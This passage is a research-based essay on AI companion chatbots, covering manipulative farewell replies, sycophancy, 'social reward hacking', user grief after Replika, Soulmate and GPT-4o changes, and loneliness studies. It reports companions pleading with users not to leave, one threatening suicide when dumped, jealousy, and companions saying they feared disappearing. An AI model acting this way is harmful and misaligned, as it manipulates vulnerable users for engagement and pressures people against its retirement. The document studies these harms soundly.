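Remarks about other people were usually milder than "disparaging" suggests. When one participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if others did not. A human friend might say the same. Another companion acted jealous of a participant's boyfriend. It objected to him, and when she visited him it sent messages asking why she was with someone else. She started calling him her "boy best friend" in front of the companion, but she told the interviewers that she didn't much like its behaviour.

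The worst case involved a Character.AI character that a user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. It insulted the participant and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway and said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

Crude pressure of this kind can turn a user against a chatbot, while influence she welcomes is more likely to persist after she reflects on it. The woman who wanted to go to the concert told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often.

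Chen and Hiniker studied 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, so they can show that these things happen but not how often. They describe the companions as *designed* to hold on to users. That may be true of some companions, but Chen and Hiniker studied conversations and users' accounts of them, and had no access to the companies' decisions.

### Staying after saying goodbye

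De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to end a conversation. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and sorted the replies by hand.

Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Replika (31%) and Character.AI (26.5%) fell in between. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would be hurt, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is made by a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing. It sent no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

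No real user sent these messages, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". Each conversation was also new and very short. The figures therefore show how the apps responded to someone new in 2025, and they may respond differently to the widower after two years.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They built a companion, had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes, and told them to say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. After the plain goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds. They stayed longest, 98 seconds, when the companion said only that it wanted to say one more thing before they went.

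Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared "one more thing" with a plain goodbye. "One more thing" made people more curious but did not lead them to expect more enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued in the first experiment. In about three-quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

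An extra minute and a half is far from dependence. Asking "what is it?" when someone has one more thing to say is also polite, and it adds at least one message. But a company that measured time in the app would count these people as more engaged, although most of them were trying to leave. The nurse could make the same mistake if she judged how much she values the conversations by how long they last.

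In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react to the app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using it was 46 after a plain goodbye, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the grab at the arm. After "one more thing" it was 43, even though people rated that reply as more manipulative than the plain goodbye. If companies respond mainly to cancellations, they will drop the pleading and keep "one more thing", the reply that holds people in the chat longest.

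Guilt had no measurable effect in the first experiment, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) cites reports of Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Guilt may have more effect after a year or two, or a user who has heard the same plea every night may have stopped noticing it.

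### Preferences that form within the relationship

A chatbot might also change a user's standards without any single message that she could identify as the cause. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) begins with how developers usually fit an AI to people's goals. They find out what people want, train the AI to provide it, and use people's feedback to check whether it does. This works well if what people want doesn't change. In a long relationship, the paper argues, the AI can change both what a person wants and how she rates what she gets. The divorced man, for example, might give his chatbot the highest rating by a standard of good company that he learned from it. The paper uses the term *socioaffective alignment* for aligning an AI with someone's goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

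Kirk and colleagues call the harmful form of this *social reward hacking*. In AI safety research, reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A companion trained for long conversations or high ratings could similarly score well by changing what its users want, at the expense of their wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because there is no culprit to look for.

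Even if preferences form within the relationship, the endorsement test can still be useful for the people it was meant for. Most users also have wants and standards from the rest of their lives, and some of these survive, which gives them a way to judge the relationship from outside. The participant with the jealous companion still knew that she didn't like jealousy. Kirk and colleagues themselves want engineers to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection if they knew about them. This would be pointless if users had lost the ability to judge.

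The idea also has little direct evidence so far. Kirk and colleagues argue for it but don't test it in an experiment, and they remark that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how people's preferences change in this way. In the month-long British trial, people who talked to a warm AI were later more interested in AI companionship, so use can shift what people want. The trial doesn't show how large such a shift becomes over several years, or whether people can still judge the chatbot independently of it.

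### Friends and partners do it too

Human relationships also shape the standards by which we judge them, as we saw with a long marriage. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) defend a relational view of the self, on which a person's preferences arise through her dealings with parents, friends, partners and the world around her. On this view, everyone judges relationships using preferences that relationships helped form. Friends also flatter each other, take sides and complain when someone leaves a party early. Why, then, should similar influence from a chatbot disqualify the nurse's approval of it?

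The objection defeats any test that demands an uninfluenced judgement, but it doesn't make all influences equal. Schiller and colleagues say that influences differ in how they shape us and how well they support our wellbeing. We already distinguish between them in human relationships. If a husband has cut his wife off from her family and tells her that they never loved her, her friends won't take her praise of the marriage at face value. The same suspicion would be justified if a chatbot did this to a user, but not merely because it is a chatbot.

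Unlike most friends, companies have a commercial interest in the user's verdict. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that blocked her after arguments. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more. A therapist also earns money from a client who keeps coming, and we don't dismiss the client's approval for that reason. But a therapist has professional duties and a professional body that can discipline her. The commercial interest matters most when the company profits from a favourable verdict and also controls what the chatbot says while the user is forming that verdict.

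A clingy message may come from training data rather than a commercial motive. Knox and colleagues list this as a possible cause, since a model may plead with people because it learned from text in which people plead. The cause hardly matters for the nurse's independence, because the message affects her in the same way. It matters more to a regulator, or to anyone guessing whether the company will fix the problem.

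Constant availability is a weaker reason for suspicion. Friends sleep, go on holiday and get fed up, and their absences give a person time to notice whether she misses them. A chatbot is always there, so she can raise any doubts about it with the chatbot as soon as they occur to her. Knox and colleagues add that such relationships have no natural end. They mention the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that sometimes grew up, found a partner and left, and suggest that a happy ending like this might make parting easier. But availability is also much of what a lonely person reasonably values in a chatbot, and she can take breaks from it if it doesn't try to stop her leaving.

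The lack of other people's opinions is more serious. If the nurse has a new boyfriend, her sister meets him, forms her own opinion and may tell her. Nobody else meets the companion, and her sister knows only what the nurse tells or shows her. A boyfriend also has his own life and opinions, so he sometimes disagrees with her or wants something different, which a flattering chatbot doesn't do. If she still has people who will contradict her, the company's interest and the chatbot's availability are much less dangerous. Seeing his friends on Thursdays does more to make the widower's approval credible than any fact about Replika's business.

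It also matters whether the user knows about the influence. Christman asks whether she would have resisted it had she noticed it. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, came close to asking real users this question. For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion called "Day", whose conversational strategies the researchers at first kept hidden from them. Some strategies made Day press for more detail about a person's feelings, while others made it change the subject. In interviews afterwards, the researchers revealed Day's aim in each conversation and the profile it had built of each user.

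Some participants felt empowered by this. Others were disenchanted and felt they had been on puppet strings. So researchers can't assume that people will or won't mind, and have to tell them and see how they react. The study had 22 participants and a chatbot that wasn't used to sell anything, so it can't show how many Replika users would react either way.

Recognising a platform's tactic may not stop it from influencing the user, either. Chen and Hiniker's participant who thought her companion might need her also said that his unprompted messages were perhaps partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt for him.

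### Ways to get some distance

A break from use stops new messages from influencing the user while she thinks. It may also weaken her desire to use the chatbot, which should make it easier to judge the habit calmly. Desire weakened in this way when Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on smartphone apps. But that result may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot, unlike a photo feed, can tell the user that it will be lonely without her.

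The nurse can make the break easier by not announcing it. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of real chat records, though more often in long ones. If she closes the app without a farewell and turns off its notifications, the chatbot can't respond to a goodbye by urging her to stay. She can also expect some pressure when she returns. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged in several years after leaving, to look over her old chats for the study, her companion told her it had missed her.

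Talking to someone else gives the user a view besides the chatbot's, but the choice of person matters. The nurse's sister has a stake in the answer and may think that only sad people talk to chatbots. A curious colleague with no stake would be better, or two people who disagree. A second chatbot is a poor substitute. OpenAI doesn't profit from the nurse's loyalty to another company's companion, but ChatGPT gets only her account, and Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested.

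In Chen and Hiniker's study, participants talked to a researcher for about an hour, and most then went through their old chats to find particular moments. Chen and Hiniker wanted to learn what had happened to the participants, and they don't report whether anyone changed their mind about the relationship. A researcher could test whether talking and rereading change people's minds by asking for their verdict before and after, and comparing them with people who answered the same questions twice but did neither.

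Researchers can also ask the question outside the product. OpenAI and Anthropic both collected users' opinions inside their own products, whereas Chen and Hiniker interviewed users over Zoom. None of these studies put the same question to the same kind of user in both settings. A company could do this inexpensively by asking a random half of its heavy users in the app, straight after a conversation, and emailing the others at noon the next day. A large gap between the two groups' answers would mean that approval in the app partly depends on when and where users are asked. Even if there were no gap, the longer influence that concerns Kirk and colleagues could still be present, because a user keeps her changed standards after she closes the app.

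Telling users that a chatbot may flatter them might reduce some of that longer influence. Cheng and colleagues suggest warnings in the interface, or lessons that prepare people for flattery as some lessons do for misinformation, but they leave testing these to future work. Their participants learned which kind of AI they had talked to only after giving their ratings. A second set of ratings would have shown whether people still wanted to return to the AI once they knew it had been instructed to agree with them.

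The nurse can try a version of this herself by searching her chat history for her sister's name and reading, during the day, everything the companion has said about her sister. If it has mostly asked sensible questions, she has less to worry about. If it has taken the nurse's side forty times out of forty, she has learned something about its advice that she couldn't have seen in any one conversation.

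These methods may give her conflicting answers. She might approve of the chatbot at night, disapprove after a month without it, and approve again once she has gone back. Her disapproval doesn't automatically count for more, since a month away could have made her forget how bad some nights were. Writing down her reasons each time and comparing them would help. She may have gone back because the chatbot steadies her after a patient dies, which is a reason from her own life, or because she thinks it must have been lonely without her, which is a reason she got from the chatbot.

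## What users say when a companion is changed or withdrawn

The nurse can choose when to spend a month without her companion, but other users had no choice because a company changed or closed their chatbot while they were still attached to it. Many of them wrote publicly about what they had lost. Their posts include some of the strongest praise users have given a chatbot, though they wrote them during a crisis, when it is hard to reflect.

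### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka, the company behind Replika, responded by removing erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, in every country. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

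De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The number of posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63. People were also posting four times as often, but the share of posts with such phrases still rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Posts did not become more negative in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused most of the change.

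Users were angry about more than losing a companion. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that mentioned mental health problems. Someone who demands a refund may be attached to the companion, or may just object to paying for a feature that no longer exists. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it to the loss of the user's Replika.

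The negative mood lasted nearly a month. But the researchers collected posts only up to the end of February, so the mood may have lasted longer, and they couldn't see how people reacted when Luka restored the feature.

They also surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend. Only a close family member scored higher. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. They gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika, so the mourning seems to be more than annoyance at losing a product. Both groups came from fan communities, the second from Replika's official ones, so they were probably more attached than most users.

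*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that another survey from the same project found more mourning and worse mental health among users who felt their companion was no longer the same one. This may be why the removal upset people who could still talk to their Replika every day.

### The closure of Soulmate

Another companion app, Soulmate, closed later in 2023. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Disrupted Companionship* that the company announced the closure about a week in advance. They attribute the closure to organisational changes and found no practical help for users, such as a refund or a way to export conversations.

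Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her study, many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users held digital funerals.

Recreating a companion is better evidence of endorsement than mourning one. It takes effort, and these users had just learned that a company could end the relationship at a week's notice, so their choice was better informed than it had been the first time. However, people would also do this if they only wanted the distress to stop. Banks heard from these users too early to learn whether they were still glad of the new companion six months later.

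### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) dates what followed from OpenAI's own records:

- *7 August 2025:* OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT. It soon restored the model after users objected.
- *27 September 2025:* Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen.
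- *29 January 2026:* OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o.
- *13 February 2026:* OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. But it had also said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". So OpenAI saw some of the attachment users were defending as a problem to fix.

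The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 of their posts, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by the reasons they gave. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. The table shows how common each type of reason was among those posts. A post could count towards two types.

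| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way GPT-4o talked and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help tailored to the user, or a shared history of work | 11% |

Many protesters could therefore say what they valued and why, unlike the wanton user on the bus. But the posts came from people campaigning under a hashtag, and anyone who was privately relieved to lose GPT-4o had little reason to join them. Only 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts, an average of nearly ten each, so a few very active people may account for much of the table.

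Some of the protest was more about OpenAI's conduct than about GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people opposed losing the model mainly because they relied on it for work or were attached to it as a companion. Being denied a choice then turned these grievances into a protest about fairness and autonomy. A person can demand that choice without endorsing her own dependence. The office worker might sign a petition to save her companion because she wants to decide for herself when to stop.

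*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using Reddit posts, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. The tone of discussion on the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI slowly improved before GPT-5 arrived, then slowly worsened. This trend is uncertain because the researchers collected the forum's highest-scoring and newest posts, along with other posts by the same users. Popular posts may be over-represented in the earlier months, and everyday complaints in the later ones.

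A few people preferred the new model. One wrote that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". This person had been attached to the older version but judged it worse once they could compare the two. Others missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. Many moved ("ported") their companions to other companies' models, as Soulmate's users had done.

### Reactions across 19 disruptions

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company disrupted people's relationships with a chatbot. For 19 cases, they had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before the change with the 14 days after it. They used software to detect signs of distress in about seven million posts and comments, and compared the results with unrelated forums to account for other influences on people's mood at the time.

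After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by about 12%, though the second estimate is less certain. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% when the company had removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship. That description fits the loss of erotic roleplay on Replika and the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but not the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter people too much, because users kept the same model throughout.

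Practical help also seems to matter. When the company gave users no help with the transition, loneliness rose more, with odds 49% higher than when it did help. The gap then narrowed by nearly 4% a day, a rate that would close it in about ten days.

These figures measure what people write on a forum, not their health. The software relies on words and short phrases, and it was trained to recognise suicidal language using posts from a forum for people in crisis. It may sometimes misclassify a post about a companion's "death" as suicidal. Do and colleagues also mostly selected disruptions that had already provoked documented complaints, so smaller changes that nobody minded are missing.

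### Defending something valued, or a symptom

A woman who asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o may be defending something she values on reflection. Perhaps she has used it for a year, tried GPT-5 for two weeks and found it worse company. If so, she is sincerely reporting what she endorses, and the removal prompted her to say so.

Her protest may also be a symptom of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) argues that attachment research supports interpreting the campaign as a grief reaction, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

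The interviews by Lee and colleagues give that warning some support. Three of the 13 people interviewed said their companion had told them it was afraid of disappearing, and these displays of vulnerability often deepened the bond. Someone who fights to save a companion because it seems afraid is acting on a reason the chatbot supplied, as is the nurse who returns because she thinks hers must have been lonely.

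But a user can be distraught at losing GPT-4o and still be right that it was good for her. Treating every protest as a symptom would make any user's defence of her companion look like proof that she shouldn't have it. It would also be a mistake to accept every protest as endorsement, because the most dependent users would then always appear to have the best relationships.

### Why grief does not settle it

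Users can grieve for a companion and still approve of their attachment to it, just as the widower's grief for his wife does not mean the marriage was bad for him. The same is true of the sadness that participants in the British trial reported.

People also grieve for attachments that they have rejected on reflection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who played a prince protected by a female knight in a chat app. He noticed that he was spending more and more time in that world, and he deleted the app because he loved his wife and children. Afterwards he wrote, "Now I feel empty."

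The strength of someone's grief is evidence of how attached she was, and perhaps of how badly she will cope, but not of whether she approved of the attachment.

### Asking the same people months later

Asking users again months later could help separate the two explanations. If a protest came mainly from craving or panic, it should fade as the person gets used to the loss, and some people should end up relieved. If it came from a considered judgement, the person should still say the relationship had been good for them, even when they no longer feel upset.

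Researchers should ask users whether they think the relationship was good for them, and whether they would go back to it if they could. "Do you still miss it?" is a poor question, because people also stop missing things that were good for them. But even when asked the better questions, some people may undervalue a companion because they can't have it, just as others overvalue one because they have nothing else.

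None of these studies followed the same people for months after a loss. De Freitas and colleagues stopped after less than four weeks, and Do and colleagues after two weeks. Wu counted posts over eight months but didn't track individual writers. Posting declined after GPT-4o's retirement, which could mean that people had accepted it, given up or left X. Lee and colleagues interviewed each person once, between October and December 2025, when GPT-4o was available again.

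Replika subscribers had lived for seven weeks without a feature that many of them had called essential when Luka restored it and let them choose whether to take it back. Luka missed the chance to record how many did and ask them why. Someone who took it back after thinking it over would have given better evidence of endorsement than any post from the first week without it. Someone who declined might have found that they were better off without the feature, or might just have stopped trusting the company.

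Researchers could similarly have used the two weeks' notice before GPT-4o's retirement to ask a group of users how much they depended on the model and whether they approved of that dependence. They could have asked the same users again in May and August to see whether the most dependent were also the ones who changed their minds.

### A relationship that a company can end

A company can change or withdraw a companion chatbot at any time, whatever users think of their attachment to it. Do and colleagues call this combination of the user's emotional investment and the provider's control *relational precarity*. Anyone who endorses their dependence on a chatbot has to count this precarity as one of the drawbacks.

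A company may have good reasons for a change, such as protecting minors, and still leave an adult user bereft. Of the 30 disruptions, 15 had to do with safety or regulation, 11 with money or the organisation, and 5 with product development (one falls into two groups). Companies gave adequate notice in 10 cases and practical help in 8.

A companion can become a stranger overnight because a regulator in another country has written to the company that runs it. People also lose friends who move away and spouses who die, but a friend who moves can usually still phone. A company can also change how a companion behaves while keeping its name and face. OpenAI's switching system replaced the model because a conversation had turned emotional, so a user could lose the model she was relying on when she most wanted it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people did not rate the AI company's influence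 on the relationship significantly lower than the companion's own.

Users have some influence over companies. They protested before Luka restored erotic roleplay and before OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025. But protests didn't prevent GPT-4o's withdrawal in February 2026, and a bankrupt company can't meet users' demands even if it wants to.

A user can limit the harm in advance by saving her conversations and writing down what she likes about the companion, so that she can try to rebuild it elsewhere. The result may disappoint her, since the people who moved to Claude found it kind but less spontaneous. Keeping up friendships that would support her if the service closed protects her better than a backup does.

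Users' reactions also depend on how the relationship ends. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure among people who had ended it themselves, while those who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix it. Hoping the company will relent is different from having a real option to go back. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update, which made the companion cold for some of them. Those users rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the old companion. Even 39 was well above the 8 among users whose companion hadn't changed and who had no restore option.

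Relying on a companion that might be withdrawn isn't always a mistake. The risk depends on how likely a closure is and how badly the person would cope with it. The widower has been through an outage and has friends to turn to, so he could reasonably decide that Replika is worth the risk. A user who has never been without her companion for a day knows much less about the risk she is accepting.

She can get some idea by imagining that the company has announced it will close in a week. If she would be sad but still glad to have had the companion, that supports her endorsement. The office worker might notice some relief along with the dread.

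## Isolated users who endorse their dependence

The housebound man feels no relief when he imagines the same announcement. He would have nobody to talk to, and he says firmly that his life is better with the companion. Of the five conditions for endorsing a dependence, he most clearly fails the one that requires real alternatives.

Real users describe similar situations. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* asked 59 Replika users why they started using it. Four said a health problem limited their mobility and left them with little company, and one young man mentioned being alone in a hospital. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, most participants lacked a supportive family, and one said, "The only one I can turn to is my AI companion."

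Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how far to trust a preference that someone formed when there was little to choose from.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book he first published in 1983, he used them against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects never to have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Likewise, if the housebound man stopped wanting company because nobody came, a council can't use his indifference to justify cancelling its visiting scheme.

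According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster used the term for a change in preference that happens without the person's awareness, because it is painful to go on wanting what one can't have. A fox who deliberately taught himself to like the fruit on the lower branches would not have an adaptive preference in this sense. Nor would the housebound man, if he says that he would love to have visitors but has learned to enjoy the companion because none come. He would be closer to having one if he had enjoyed company for forty years and now insisted that people had never been worth the trouble.

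Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

Martha Nussbaum disagreed with Elster, and thought the problem lies in what a person has come to prefer rather than in how the preference formed. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains her view, most adults gave up hope of becoming a great opera singer without noticing, and nothing is wrong with the ambitions they have now. She lists central opportunities to which everyone is entitled, including the opportunity for emotional attachments, and an opportunity stays on the list even if someone is used to living without it. On this view, the man's contentment does not reduce his claim to human company.

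Elizabeth Barnes objects that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss what disabled people say when they say their lives are good. If a disability means lacking something on Nussbaum's list, a disabled person's preference for their own life looks like a coping mechanism, and the theorist can ignore it. The approach also risks being circular, because the list is supposed to come from people with reliable preferences, but a preference is reliable only if it favours what is on the list. The housebound man may well be disabled, in which case Barnes's objection applies to him directly.

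Serene Khader tries to keep Nussbaum's concern without insulting the people it is about. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees deprived people as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. On her account, their preferences are flawed because they don't lead to flourishing lives, but the people who hold them may still be autonomous.

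### A sound choice in unjust circumstances

People who are uneasy about the housebound man may think his preference isn't really his own, because isolation produced it without his noticing. Or they may accept that his choice is sound but object that others left him without a better one.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* draws a similar distinction. A *well-being adaptive* preference is formed irrationally and is a poor guide to the person's interests. A *justice adaptive* preference may be quite rational but is a poor guide to what others owe the person.

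The paper illustrates this with figures Amartya Sen cited from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were in worse health. Their answers were therefore a poor guide to who needed medical care more. But the widows weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Khader points out that a widow who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later.

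If the first complaint is right, the man's approval counts for much less in the endorsement test. If only the second is right, his approval still counts, and the criticism applies to his relatives, neighbours and whoever runs local services. He can think clearly, choose to keep the companion, and still have a legitimate grievance that he needs it so much.

Judging from what he says, the second complaint fits him better. He hasn't talked himself into believing that the companion is a person or that human company is worthless, and he could probably show this by accepting a visitor. A fox who accepts a grape can't have been very sure it was sour, but the man never claimed that visitors were no good, so welcoming one would be consistent with what he has said. Turning the visitor away would be harder to interpret, because he might be embarrassed about the state of the house, be out of practice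 at talking to people, or have always liked being alone.

### Compared with what?

Whether he is right that the companion makes his life better depends on what he would do otherwise. He might sit alone, watch television or talk to someone on the phone. Researchers have compared chatbots with something close to each of these, though not among housebound people.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments behind the finding that companion chatbots relieve loneliness over a day and a week. In one, from April 2023, online workers rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes in one of five ways.

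| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching or browsing YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as the human stranger. It did much better than doing nothing, but that is a weak comparison because people in that group had to put away their devices and be alone with their thoughts, which few housebound people with a television would do for an evening. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube was less than four points, and the groups were so small that the true advantage could be much larger or close to zero.

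The second row isn't a fair comparison with the others because it includes only the 37% of that group who believed the deception. About half of all recruits failed a question checking that they had understood the task, but the results held when the researchers included them.

In another experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about six points during an average conversation, and on four of the seven days people were significantly less lonely afterwards than the comparison group. The relief didn't build up from one day to the next. De Freitas (2026) reviews this research in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and calls the relief acute and not durable. Temporary relief may be all the housebound man wants, just as people with arthritis take a painkiller every evening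 without expecting it to cure their joints.

The feeling of being heard seems to matter most. When De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model, the caring companion reduced loneliness by nearly 9 points. A formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2, and a chatbot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar didn't reduce it. Most people who confide in ChatGPT get much warmer replies than the formal assistant gave, so the result doesn't show that they need a specialised companion app.

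### A random student and a supportive chatbot

The chatbot looks worse compared with a person over a longer period. The two-week trial with new students compared a supportive chatbot with a one-sentence journal and with texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a fellow student and by about 2% in each of the other two.

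The chatbot, called Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. UBC quotes the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggesting that Sam's users lacked the chance to give something back. The students did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. But this explanation came after the results, and the trial didn't test it by varying how much care people could give.

There are more ordinary explanations too. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. By the end, a third of the human group had swapped contact details. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

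Most of these students weren't very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of people their own age. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, said AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. So the trial is weak evidence of how much the housebound man gets from his companion, but it gives some reason to think he would get more from a person, if he had one.

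The researchers found each student a partner, but nobody has done that for him. Commenting on the trial, Freeland Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than bots, "but only if we ask people to show up". They could do so by telephone. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced people's loneliness by ringing them two to five times a week, for about ten minutes each time. A man who can't leave his house could join a programme like that, if one exists where he lives.

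He has good reason, then, to keep the companion if the alternative is an empty evening, and fairly good reason if the alternative is television. A regular caller would probably do more for his loneliness over the months, but he could have both, and the caller won't be available at three in the morning.

### What lonely Replika users report

In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). These students were much lonelier than those in the trial. On a standard questionnaire, 90% were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Most nonetheless felt that they had a reasonable amount of support, though some may have been counting Replika as part of it.

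About 63% described at least one benefit, most often having a friend who was always there and didn't judge them. Thirty people (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

All of these benefits are self-reported. Maples and colleagues had no comparison group and no measurements from before people started using the app. They recruited current users who had stayed for at least a month, so most people who had found Replika useless or upsetting would have left before the survey. Replika referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, and some of the thirty may have been helped more by a crisis line than by the chatbot. The researchers warn of selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such chatbots work.

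Self-reports are better evidence of what people value than of how a product affected them. A student who says that Replika kept her alive can't know what she would have done without it. But she is unlikely to be wrong about being grateful for it, and gratitude for its role over a whole period of her life is closer to endorsement than a rating of one conversation is. However, if Replika made no difference to whether she lived, her endorsement is partly based on a mistake.

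### Reasons to accept his answer

The comfort an isolated user gets is real, whatever its source. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker goes further and defends what she calls *e-friendship*. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) reports her view that a person can be fond of a robot, want to spend time with it and not want it to come to harm, even though it doesn't care about them in return. She also thinks such relationships can give people much of the health and happiness they get from human company.

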